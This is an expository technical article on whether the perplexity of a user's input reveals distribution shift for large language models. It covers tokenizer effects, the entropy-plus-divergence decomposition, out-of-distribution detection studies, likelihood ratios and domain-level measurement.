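# Distribution shift between the training text and the deployed use of large language models, and what input perplexity reveals about it

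## How language models learn from text and what perplexity measures

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given what comes before it. Developers train it on one very large mixture of text, mostly web pages, and people then use it on another, such as hospital notes, contracts, messages in a regional dialect, and questions about a minor composer. Researchers call a difference between the two mixtures distribution shift, and models often do worse where the difference is large. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicted a text. Researchers can calculate it from the model's probabilities without an answer key, which makes it an attractive warning sign. The reasoning is that if a user's text has high perplexity, it is unlike the training data and the reply deserves less trust.

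### Predicting the next token

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates prediction with the words "so long and thanks for". A model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other continuations less. To produce text, a program draws one continuation according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer string. The idea goes back to the late 1940s and Claude Shannon, who studied how much information English contains by having people guess a passage letter by letter and correcting each wrong guess.

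Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, uses Shannon's game to set the network's internal numbers. The network receives running text and outputs probabilities for the next item. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the item that actually came next. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion such numbers, was pre-trained on more than 15 trillion items. The network learns much more than grammar this way. Completing "The square root of 4 is" takes arithmetic, and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* takes a fact about Virginia Woolf. The network can learn such a fact only from text that states or implies it.

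The make-up of the training text therefore matters. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a series of web snapshots produced by a nonprofit. Before training, developers remove duplicates, boilerplate and pages that a classifier marks as toxic. Jurafsky and Martin point out that these classifiers often flag harmless text in minority dialects such as African American English. Authors from the United States and other developed countries also wrote a disproportionate share of the material. As a result, some users' ways of writing are scarce in the training text.

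A model fresh from pre-training continues text and does not reliably follow requests. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model from OpenAI produced a similar request about gravity. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, a further round of next-token training on example requests and responses, often hundreds of thousands of them. The model learns to predict only the responses, with the requests as context, so it gets no direct practice in predicting what users write. Its ability to do so rests mainly on pre-training. Later stages reward responses that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. These stages change the same internal numbers, so they may also alter the probabilities the model assigns to requests, even though they target only its output.

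A language model predicts tokens, which are words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. A fixed procedure called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens before the network processes it. Byte-pair encoding, a common method for building a tokenizer, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces, so no word is wholly unknown. A tokenizer's fertility is the average number of tokens it produces per word. Fertility is not far above one for ordinary English, but in Jurafsky and Martin's example, the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens, a fertility of 2.25. Technical terms and dialect spellings in English can also split into several tokens.

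### Surprisal, cross-entropy and perplexity

Take a text of N tokens, t₁ to t_N. The surprisal of a token, also called its token loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

surprisal(tᵢ) = −ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat; with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, and one nat equals about 1.44 bits. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal per token, and perplexity is its exponential:

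cross-entropy H = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = exp(H) = p(t₁, …, t_N)^(−1/N)

The last expression holds because the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Pre-training minimises this cross-entropy, so perplexity is the training objective on another scale, applied to any text an investigator chooses.

Suppose a model reads "the nurse charted anuria" (anuria is a failure to produce urine), and each word is one token. The probabilities below are invented.

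| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | 1 / probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |
| nurse | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 |
| charted | 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 |
| anuria | 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 |

The surprisals add up to 8.99 nats, for a mean of about 2.25 and a perplexity of about 9.5. Multiplying the values in the last column and taking the fourth root gives the same figure. A model that spread its probability evenly over nine or ten candidates at every step would have about this perplexity, though no step in the example looks like that. The one medical term accounts for just over half of the total surprisal. If the model had given it a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would have been about 3.6. An average over a whole text can therefore hide a single hard word or make a mostly ordinary sentence look strange.

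Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so it can be used to compare different models on the same text or different texts under the same model. In *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) compared three very simple models, trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 for a model that used only the frequency of each word, 170 for one that took the preceding word into account, and 109 for one that took the two preceding words into account. Input perplexity, the perplexity of the text that a user supplies, is used to compare texts under the same model, and findings from comparisons of models do not necessarily apply to it. Every probability in the formula also depends on the preceding text, so the word "anuria" will usually have a lower surprisal after a page of kidney medicine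 than at the start of a chat.

### Comparing across tokenizers

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the tokenizer produces. Suppose two models each give a certain string a probability of 2⁻²⁰, and so predict it equally well. If one model's tokenizer splits the string into 4 tokens, that model's perplexity is 2^(20/4) = 32. If the other's splits it into 10, the perplexity is 2^(20/10) = 4. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokenizer design, describes this effect as a bias against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

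The effect is large with real tokenizers. Meeus, Rathé and colleagues (2024), in *ChocoLlama*, adapted Meta's Llama 2 to Dutch, once with its original, mainly English tokenizer and once with a tokenizer built on Dutch text. The Dutch tokenizer turned the same collection into 22.6 billion tokens instead of 32 billion, a reduction of 29.4%. At that ratio, a perplexity of 8 under the original tokenizer corresponds to about 19 under the Dutch one, even though both predict the text equally well. To correct for this, Meeus and colleagues multiplied each perplexity by the ratio of the token counts, about 0.71. The exact conversion raises the perplexity to the power 0.71 instead, because the token count divides the logarithm of the probability. Multiplying brings 19 down only to about 13, while the exact conversion returns the original 8. They reported that the two Dutch models ended training at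 similar normalised perplexities, but for any raw perplexity above about 3.3, the exact conversion would have put the model with the Dutch tokenizer ahead. That would fit their benchmarks, where the instruction-tuned version of that model did better.

The usual remedy is to divide by a length that belongs to the text itself. Bits per byte is the total surprisal in bits divided by the number of bytes that the text occupies in UTF-8, the standard digital encoding of text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from cross-entropy in nats:

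bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × H / ln 2

If the string in the first example is 20 bytes long, both models score 1 bit per byte. The sentence about the nurse is 24 bytes long and carries about 13 bits of surprisal, or 0.54 bits per byte. *zip2zip* (2025), a paper on adaptive tokenizers, defines per-byte perplexity as token perplexity raised to the power 1/η, where η is the average number of bytes per token. For the 20-byte string, per-byte perplexity is 2 under both tokenizers: 32^(1/5) = 2 under one and 4^(1/2) = 2 under the other.

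Bits per byte gives identical predictions identical scores, but it still measures the tokenizer and the network together. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) showed this with models that had learned nothing and spread probability evenly over their vocabulary. The vocabulary size that scored best was about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi and about 117,000 on Russian. The tokenizer affects these scores because byte-pair encoding uses frequency data to turn common strings into single tokens, so an even spread over tokens favours common strings.

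Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared 85 trained models that shared their layers and training documents but had different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte on a benchmark's text and the benchmark score ranged from +0.02 for a grammar test to −0.30 for mathematical word problems, where a strong link would be near −1. Part of the reason is that the surprisal of a correct answer depends on its format and exact wording, which a grader ignores. These results give reason to doubt that better prediction of a text always brings better work on it, but they compare different models, so they don't show how well perplexity sorts the inputs of a single model.

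Bits per byte is not a fair way to compare texts in different scripts, because UTF-8 uses one byte for an unaccented English letter and usually three for a Chinese character.

### Distribution shift

Much of machine learning assumes that the cases a system handles in use come from the same source as its training examples. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) state this formally in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. If X is the input and Y is the right output, there is no shift when the joint distribution P(X, Y) is the same in training and in use. The joint distribution is the product of P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X), which output is right for a given input, and either factor can change.

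A change in P(X) alone is called covariate shift. In Tamang and colleagues' example, an image classifier trained on dogs sitting on grass is given a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The picture is unusual, but the right label is still "dog". A request in a dialect that is rare in the training text is a similar case, if the same request in the standard language has the same right answer. A change in P(Y | X) is called concept shift or semantic shift. For example, if a tax authority raises the turnover at which a business must register, the right answer to "At what turnover must I register?" changes even though the question is worded as before. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, adds label shift, in which the proportions of the answers change while the inputs that belong to each answer look the same.

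Input perplexity can detect only some of the shift between training text and deployed use. Jurafsky and Martin give an example it does detect, using a toy language whose only words are three colours. A model trained mostly on "red" gives red a probability of 0.8 and blue and green 0.1 each. Its perplexity is 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", but 6.6 on a text with four blues and one red. An untrained model that gives each colour a probability of one third would score 3 on either text, so the trained model does worse on the second text than it would have with no training. Real corpora can differ nearly as much. When Jurafsky and Martin trained simple models on Shakespeare and on the *Wall Street Journal*, the sentences that the two sets of models generated had hardly even a short phrase in common.

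Input perplexity cannot reveal the error caused by the amended tax rule, whatever threshold or unit is chosen. It depends only on the model's parameters and the wording of the input, and the amendment changes neither. The same question therefore has exactly the same perplexity before and after the amendment, even when the model's answer has become wrong.

Research on the mismatch between training text and use often concerns three kinds of input: specialised terms, dialects and niche facts. Specialised terms are the vocabulary of a profession or subject, such as "anuria" in medicine. Some look like ordinary words. In contract law, "consideration" means what each side gives in exchange, and a model can assign the word a high probability but still miss the legal sense. Dialects differ from the standard language in grammar, vocabulary and spelling. The most studied pair is Standard American English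 (SAE) and African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which has words that other varieties lack, such as "finna", a marker of the immediate future. Niche facts appear in few documents. A question about an obscure painter's birthplace may differ from thousands of questions in the training data only in the name, so most of its tokens are easy to predict even if the training text doesn't contain the answer.

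### Two claims about high perplexity

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, an online collection hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, has an entry on perplexity that puts the common view compactly. Changes in perplexity between datasets, according to the entry, "can indicate distribution shift, degradation, or poor generalization", and this makes the measure "a practical proxy for reliability". The OECD does not vet or endorse the entries, so the wording represents a widespread opinion and no official finding. It runs together two claims:

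1. High input perplexity shows that a text is unlike the training data.
2. A model will handle a text badly if the text is unlike its training data.

High perplexity does not necessarily mean that a text differs from the training data or that the model will respond badly to it. A list of random serial numbers has high perplexity however many such lists the training data contained, because part of any text's cross-entropy is intrinsic entropy, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model. A model may also give a good answer to a message full of unfamiliar spellings, much as a good image classifier still labels the dog in the raincoat correctly. And a model may fail on input that is both familiar and easy to predict, as with the amended rule.

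A correlation between perplexity and errors does not establish that perplexity tracks the mismatch between training text and deployed use, or that this mismatch causes failure. Questions full of rare medical terms may produce more errors because the terms are rare in the training text, or because the medicine is hard. Testing whether perplexity tracks mismatch requires independent knowledge of the training data, such as a count of the documents that mention a fact. Testing whether mismatch causes failure requires changing the wording or the training while holding the difficulty of the task fixed.

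## What theory says perplexity can and cannot reveal

Part of a text's cross-entropy is intrinsic entropy, as in the example of the random serial numbers, and only the rest can come from mismatch. An identity from information theory separates the two. Most attempts to make perplexity a better warning sign aim to measure the mismatch alone.

### Entropy plus divergence

Let P be the true distribution of texts in a domain and Q the model's distribution. The expected surprisal of a text x from that domain is

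H(P, Q) = −E[ln Q(x)]

where E averages over texts from P. Adding and subtracting ln P(x) inside the average gives

H(P, Q) = −E[ln P(x)] + E[ln P(x) − ln Q(x)] = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the intrinsic entropy of the domain and does not depend on the model. KL(P‖Q), the KL divergence, is the extra surprisal caused by differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise, and it is the only part of the cross-entropy that measures mismatch. For texts of N tokens, dividing each term by N gives values per token. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the same quantities in terms of compression. Cross-entropy is the average encoded length of text from P under a code designed for Q, entropy is the shortest average length that any code can reach, and the divergence is the difference between the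 two.

Take two domains with invented values, in nats per token. Domain A might be standardised laboratory reports, and domain B informal messages between friends.

| Domain | Intrinsic entropy | KL divergence | Cross-entropy | Perplexity | Lowest possible perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 4.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 24.5 | 20.1 |

The model fits B better than A, since a perfect model of B would cut perplexity by only 18%, compared with 63% for a perfect model of A. But B has twice the perplexity of A, so a warning system that used raw perplexity would flag B first.

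As Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, the entropy of the training data is constant, so lowering the cross-entropy during training lowers the model's divergence from the data by the same amount. Entropy also cancels out of a comparison between two models on the same text, but not out of a comparison between two texts scored by one model, which is how people use input perplexity.

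Nobody can observe the entropy of a domain directly, but any model's expected cross-entropy is an upper bound on it, because the divergence is never negative. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates the entropy of 10,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text, at about 0.71 bits per byte. On the same scale, it estimates a median divergence of 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version, and 2.2 between two models picked at random. These estimates suggest that divergence and entropy can be of similar size, although they measure distances between models rather than between a model and the true distribution.

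The identity describes an average over a domain, whereas a user supplies one text. For a single text,

−ln Q(x) = −ln P(x) + ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

and the last term can be negative, because a model may happen to give a particular text more probability than its true share. In a message of fifteen words, the luck of the wording can easily outweigh the divergence.

Short messages also lack context. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) extends the identity to a model that sees only the last l tokens. If P_l is the best possible predictor with that much context, the model's divergence from the full truth is

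KL(P‖Q_l) = [H(P_l) − H(P)] + KL(P_l‖Q_l)

The bracketed term is the extra surprisal caused by the missing context, and even a perfect predictor would have it. The opening words of a chat are harder to predict for a similar reason, so part of their surprisal has nothing to do with how well the model learned the subject.

Rarity in the training text has only a limited direct effect on the divergence. Suppose a domain with distribution P makes up a share w of the training documents, and the model has learned the whole mixture perfectly. Then Q(x) is at least w × P(x) for every text, so the divergence over an entire text is at most −ln w. For a domain that supplies one document in a million, that is 13.8 nats in total, or about 0.14 nats per token in a text of 100 tokens. A much larger divergence means the model has learned the domain imperfectly. Scarce data makes imperfect learning likely,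 but how closely perplexity follows scarcity has to be measured.

### Why unfamiliar inputs can be easy to predict

In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed safeguarding neural networks by training a second model to estimate the probability of each input and refusing to answer when that probability is too low. Detecting such inputs later became known as out-of-distribution detection. The idea seemed sound until 2018, when tests by Nalisnick and colleagues on deep generative models cast doubt on it.

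Glow is a model that assigns probabilities to images. After training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it gave new CIFAR-10 photographs an average surprisal of 3.46 bits per dimension, the image counterpart of bits per byte. It gave photographs of house numbers, which were absent from its training data, an average of only 2.39. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave 2.96 to new clothing and 1.83 to handwritten digits. Two other kinds of model behaved the same way, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens.

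The identity explains how this can happen. Unfamiliar inputs get lower average surprisal than familiar ones whenever their lower entropy outweighs their higher divergence. House numbers are visually simple, so a poor model of them can still predict most of their pixels. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained Glow on the house numbers themselves, and it then scored 2.06 bits. On that comparison, roughly 0.33 of the 2.39 bits came from mismatch and the rest from the images. The identity also explains why the model trained on house numbers did not give higher probability to the animals and vehicles, since no model can push the average surprisal of those photographs below their entropy. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) measured complexity separately and confirmed its role, finding that generative models gave lower probability to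 more complex images.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, offered another explanation, which a biased coin illustrates. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a perplexity of 1.11 per toss. But almost every real sequence contains some tails, and the typical perplexity is about 1.38, so a run of 100 heads is suspicious because its perplexity is too low. The paper proposes testing whether an input's probability is close to the usual value for familiar data, and flagging inputs whose probability is too high or too low. This test caught several of the image sets that tests based on raw probability had missed.

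Language models can also assign lower perplexity to unfamiliar text than to familiar text. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on one dataset and used its perplexity to pick out examples from another. They measured performance by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar example has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means the detector is consistently wrong. In one test set, each example had the phrase "and true is true" appended five times, and AUROC was 0.20. In another, each example paired two nearly identical sentences that differed by an antonym, and AUROC was 0.05. Repetition is easy to predict, so the unfamiliar examples tended to have lower perplexity than the familiar ones.

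Perplexity detected unfamiliar text far better than a classifier's confidence in its own answer when style or subject matter changed. With single sentences from film reviews as the familiar text, perplexity's AUROC was 0.98 against longer film reviews and 0.99 against Yelp reviews of businesses, while confidence reached 0.66 and 0.58. Confidence did better when the unfamiliar examples came from the same news site but belonged to categories missing from training, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.60 for perplexity. Most tokens in a text reflect its general style, and perplexity weighs all tokens equally, whether or not they bear on the answer.

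Arora and colleagues also recorded how well classifiers performed after each change of dataset, which bears on whether a detectable mismatch leads to failure. A sentiment classifier trained on the film-review sentences scored 93.8% on new ones and 94.4% on Yelp, although perplexity separated the two datasets almost perfectly. A classifier trained on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, scored 90.1% on SNLI but only 67.5% on RTE, a similar dataset. Perplexity separated these two slightly less well, with an AUROC of 0.95.

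The datasets differ in difficulty, so neither comparison isolates the effect of mismatch. A fairer baseline is a classifier trained on the target dataset, which in the same experiments scored 98.2% on Yelp and 75.1% on RTE. Measured against that baseline, the move to Yelp lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and the move to RTE by 7.6, about a third of the apparent fall. RTE has a small training set, so its baseline may be too low and the true loss larger. A drop in accuracy can therefore reflect both difficulty and unfamiliarity, just as perplexity reflects both entropy and divergence.

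Some of the most dramatic failures in this literature come from differences in text length, so they are not evidence against perplexity. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) scored whole texts by their total probability under Llama 2 7B. AUROC was 0.008 when long newsgroup posts were the familiar text and short film-review sentences were the unfamiliar text. Every extra token lowers a text's total probability, so the short sentences almost always looked more familiar. Arora and colleagues chose perplexity because it avoids this problem by averaging log-probability over tokens.

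### Scoring against a reference

If the entropy of a text is unknown, one remedy is to subtract something that contains the same entropy. The most direct choice is the cross-entropy of a second model, trained on the domain in question. Calling that model D,

H(P, Q) − H(P, D) = KL(P‖Q) − KL(P‖D)

The entropy cancels out in the difference. Since the specialist model D is never perfect, the difference understates the mismatch. If D reached a cross-entropy of 1.6 nats on domain A from the table, the difference would be 0.9 nats, while the true divergence is 1.0. The method needs plenty of text from the domain, some of it held back from training for the comparison. It also needs either a shared tokenizer or a measure such as bits per byte.

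A likelihood ratio applies the same subtraction to a single input. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed one for DNA, in which a detector should notice sequences from newly discovered bacteria. Raw probability did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63, because it depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, a broad statistic that says little about the species. Ren and colleagues treated each input as a mixture of background and meaningful content. They trained a second, background model on the same data after randomly changing some of the letters, typically 10 to 20%, which destroyed the fine patterns and left the overall composition. The score is

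ln p(x) − ln p_background(x)

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels and only the meaningful part remains. AUROC rose to 0.76 for DNA, and from 0.09 to 0.99 for distinguishing images of clothing from handwritten digits. In the image comparison, the number of black pixels had been driving the raw score, and both models predicted those pixels equally well.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that many organisations already have both a general language model and a version fine-tuned on their own material, so they can compute the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to a text. A text that the general model predicts relatively well and the fine-tuned model relatively badly probably comes from outside the fine-tuning domain. In the comparison where raw probability had an AUROC of 0.008, the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. On requests to a voice assistant,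 with some types of request held out as unfamiliar, using the ratio raised AUROC from 0.91 to 0.99.

The ratio did worse on questions, the kind of input that matters most for deployed chatbots. For a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 0.21 against one set of general questions and 0.13 against another, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, though it reached 0.97 against a third. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results to questions being short and uninformative. Scoring the model's answer instead gave 0.64, 0.61 and 0.92 on the same three sets. Raw probability beat the ratio on text-message spam, 0.96 to 0.87. Spammers misspell words on purpose, which makes a general model of ordinary language a poor reference for their messages.

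*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) showed that the reference term, which accounts for how predictable a text ought to be, is useful in detecting AI-written text. Detectors often treat low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship, so they wrongly flag formal human prose, which is predictable. With raw perplexity, formal human writers looked more machine-like than informal ones, with an AUROC of 0.78. Restoring the reference term lowered the AUROC to 0.51, which is about chance.

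Paired texts provide a baseline for surprisal without a second model. If two passages say the same thing in different words, such as the same question in a standard and a non-standard dialect, their content is roughly equally unpredictable, so a difference in surprisal comes mainly from the wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) measures altered versions of factual statements in this way, after checking that perplexity follows the counts of word sequences in one model's training data. The match in unpredictability is only approximate. For example, a variety with several accepted spellings for a word has a little more entropy than one with a single spelling. The comparison should use total surprisal because the two versions may contain different numbers of tokens.

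Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* why a model's probability for an input must be compared with some reference. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input x came from somewhere other than the training distribution depends on the ratio p(x | elsewhere) / p(x), and the denominator alone does not determine the ratio. In their one-dimensional example, familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2. The most accurate model of the familiar data is also centred on 0, but a badly wrong model centred far to the left detects unfamiliar data better, because its probabilities fall steadily from left to right and so give unfamiliar points lower scores on the whole. Similarly, in image data, deliberately degrading a model of the familiar images steadily improved detection. A language model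 can therefore get better at predicting text without its perplexity becoming better at detecting unfamiliar text.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) showed that for continuous data such as images, a change of coordinates changes which inputs look improbable, even under a perfect model. This objection has less force for text, because text is discrete and re-encoding a string reversibly does not change its probability. However, the average log-probability per token still depends on the tokenizer.

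The ratio's numerator is hard to choose for a general-purpose chatbot. A hospital can compare a medical model with a general one, but a model pre-trained on most of the public web has no obvious broader model to represent everything else. The problem also remains open for images. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists likelihood ratios, complexity corrections and typicality tests among the remedies since 2018, and objects that all of them reduce a model's response to one or a few numbers. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) returns to entropy as its approach to the problem.

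Other researchers use a network's internal activity instead of probability. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested a summariser trained on BBC articles. The perplexity of its summaries had an AUROC of 0.42 for detecting articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and 0.83 for detecting Reddit posts. A detector that used the internal vectors for each output token, rather than their plain average, reached 0.94 and 0.99.

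### Confident errors at almost no perplexity

Everything above concerns the probability of an input. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies the perplexity of a model's predictions when the right output is known, and whether developers can safely use it to choose between models. Only parts of its results carry over to input perplexity.

The theorem rests on four assumptions and uses a simple task in which a model must copy a string of 0s and 1s.

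- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design of large language models, and its method of encoding positions satisfies a condition called compactness. Most methods in common use do.
- The model always outputs the most probable bit.
- Every probability stays above some small positive floor.
- There is an infinite string α such that the model copies every initial stretch of it correctly, with a probability of at least 1 − γ for each correct bit, where γ is below one half.

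Under these assumptions, for any margin ε > 0 and every sufficiently large length N, there is a string β of length N that the model copies wrongly, although

log-perplexity(β) < −ln(1 − γ) + ε

where log-perplexity is the average surprisal of the correct output. If the model copies α with certainty, γ is 0, and the log-perplexity of the wrongly copied strings approaches zero as N grows.

The proof builds on a continuity theorem that Pasten and colleagues published in 2025. In a transformer of this type, changing a small enough fraction of the input while leaving the last symbol alone barely changes the output probabilities. If one bit is flipped in a very long stretch of α, the model still outputs the original string, which is now wrong in one place. The floor limits the surprisal that this error can add, and averaging divides it by N. With a floor of one in a million, the error adds at most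 13.8 nats, which raises the log-perplexity over 10,000 bits by at most 0.0014.

Veličković and colleagues tested the effect on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model, by prompting it to copy either a row of zeros or the same row with a 1 at the end. As the rows grew longer, the probability of the correct final 1 fell sharply while the log-perplexities of the two cases converged. The curves were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to the string. The theorem proves that the model will get some very long string wrong, but it gives no estimate of how often such strings occur in ordinary use. When a program samples outputs at random, the conclusion holds only if the chance of an error anywhere in the string stays small.

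The theorem does not apply to prompts, since a prompt has no correct version to copy, but a prompt's perplexity still depends on the average surprisal of its tokens. Suppose a clinical history of 2,000 tokens contains one unfamiliar drug name with a surprisal of 14 nats. The name contributes 0.007 nats to the average and raises the history's perplexity by less than 1%, even if the answer depends entirely on that drug.

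Averaging is not the only problem that Veličković and colleagues identify. They consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1 − γ. Its log-perplexity is

L = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

Setting L equal for two models gives an iso-perplexity curve, which shows how accurate a more confident model must be to match the other's perplexity. A model that is right 70% of the time with 70% confidence has a perplexity of 1.84. A model that is right 80% of the time with 99% confidence is more accurate but has a higher perplexity, 2.53. It would need an accuracy of about 87% to match the first model. A more accurate model can also have a higher perplexity because it is less confident. One that is right 90% of the time with 60% confidence has a higher perplexity than one that is right 77% of the time with 80% confidence. These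 curves assume there is a right answer, so they don't provide a rule for interpreting the perplexity of a prompt.

To see how often such misjudgements occur, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to classify whether each contained an odd or even number of 1s. They saved a copy of the model every 100 steps during 5,000 steps of training and tested each copy on new strings of familiar length and on strings of 128 bits. On familiar lengths, the correlation between log-perplexity and a measure of accuracy was −0.94, so ranking the copies by perplexity was almost correct. On the long strings, the correlation was positive. The copy that was most accurate on long strings had one of the worst perplexities there because it was among the most confident, and confident mistakes raise perplexity more.

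This is direct evidence that lower perplexity need not mean higher accuracy under distribution shift, though it comes from one small model and one artificial task. It also comes from comparing versions of a model on the same inputs. If lower perplexity goes with lower accuracy across those versions, it does not follow that the same holds across many inputs to one finished model.

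## Perplexity measured on domain text, by corpus and by token

Theory does not determine how much intrinsic entropy and averaging distort perplexity on real text. Measurements on large corpora give some idea, but the figures depend heavily on how researchers prepare and score the text.

### Measuring perplexity on a domain

Suppose a hospital wants to know how well a model predicts cardiology notes. If the hospital can see the probabilities the model assigns to input tokens, it can measure this in six steps.

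1. Collect notes that the model did not see in training, along with general text of similar length, date and formatting. Text written after the model's training ended is the safest choice.
2. Fix the context length and the input format. Score each document on its own, and cut long documents in the same way in both collections.
3. Record the surprisal of every token.
4. Mark the specialised terms, and add up the surprisals of the tokens within each term.
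5. Convert each collection's total surprisal to bits per byte.
6. Compare the notes with the general text, first as a whole and then for the terms alone.

Adding up the surprisals within a term matters because the later tokens of a word are often easy to predict once the first is known. Suppose a tokenizer splits "anuria" into "an" and "uria", with surprisals of 7 nats and 1 nat. The term's total surprisal is 8 nats, but the average of 4 nats per token would make it look much easier to predict. Cutting long documents into segments also removes context from the first tokens of each new segment. A sliding window, in which consecutive segments overlap, restores the context but makes the model process some tokens twice.

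Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) worked out many of these rules for Paloma, a benchmark of English text and code, in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*. To decide how much text to collect, they repeatedly drew random samples of different sizes from C4, a corpus of filtered web pages, and scored them with an open model. The variation in scores between samples shrank steadily as the samples grew, and the team chose a target of about 100,000 tokens per domain. That may still be too little for domains with long documents, because a few dozen books can reach the target.

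Comparing with general text in the last step controls for length and format, but not for entropy. Scoring both collections with a second model trained on cardiology text, as in the likelihood ratios described earlier, helps separate entropy from mismatch.

Medical researchers still use scores of this kind. *CardioLM* (2026) uses small cardiology models to score clinical cases in seven languages. These models predict a hidden token from the words on both sides, so the paper reports pseudo-perplexity, which is not comparable with the perplexity of a left-to-right model. The paper also cautions that a generic model may put most of its probability on one likely token and so score well whenever that token is correct.

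### What distorts the measurement

Short texts tend to have higher perplexity because the model has less context. Paloma includes tweet-length posts from the social network Gab and discussions from the message board 4chan, which it joins into long threads. Perplexity was high on the Gab posts and low on the 4chan threads, a contrast Magnusson and colleagues attribute mainly to document length. Length also distorts comparisons between brief chat messages and full articles. Scoring only the first 50 tokens of every text would remove much of this effect.

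Memorised passages lower perplexity. Magnusson and colleagues cite earlier work in which near-duplicates in the training data lowered the perplexity of test documents by several points. For their own models, they deleted every training document that shared a paragraph of at least 13 words with the test text, which removed between 0.002% and 2.8% of the documents, depending on the corpus. Outsiders cannot do the same for a commercial model whose training data are secret. Testing on recent text helps, although a new contract may repeat clauses from thousands of older ones.

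Formatting also affects perplexity, since newlines and punctuation marks count as much as medical terms. A laboratory result in a table may have a very different perplexity from the same result in a sentence.

Instruction tuning also affects perplexity. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports slightly higher perplexity on Polish text after instruction tuning. The paper attributes the rise to plain text lacking the chat template used in tuning, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. If the rise is the same for all text, it cancels out in a comparison of domain and general text under one tuned model. But tuning may affect some kinds of text more than others, so it is safer to also measure perplexity under the base model, the version before instruction tuning, if the developer has released it.

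### How an average hides specialised terms

A hypothetical clinical note has 100 tokens. Of these, 95 are ordinary, with a loss of 2 nats each, and the other 5 belong to medical terms. The table compares a model that predicts the medical terms poorly with one that predicts them much better.

| Surprisal per term token (nats) | Total surprisal (nats) | Mean (nats) | Perplexity of the note | Perplexity of the term tokens alone |
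|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 230 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 2,981 |
| 4 | 210 | 2.1 | 8.2 | 55 |

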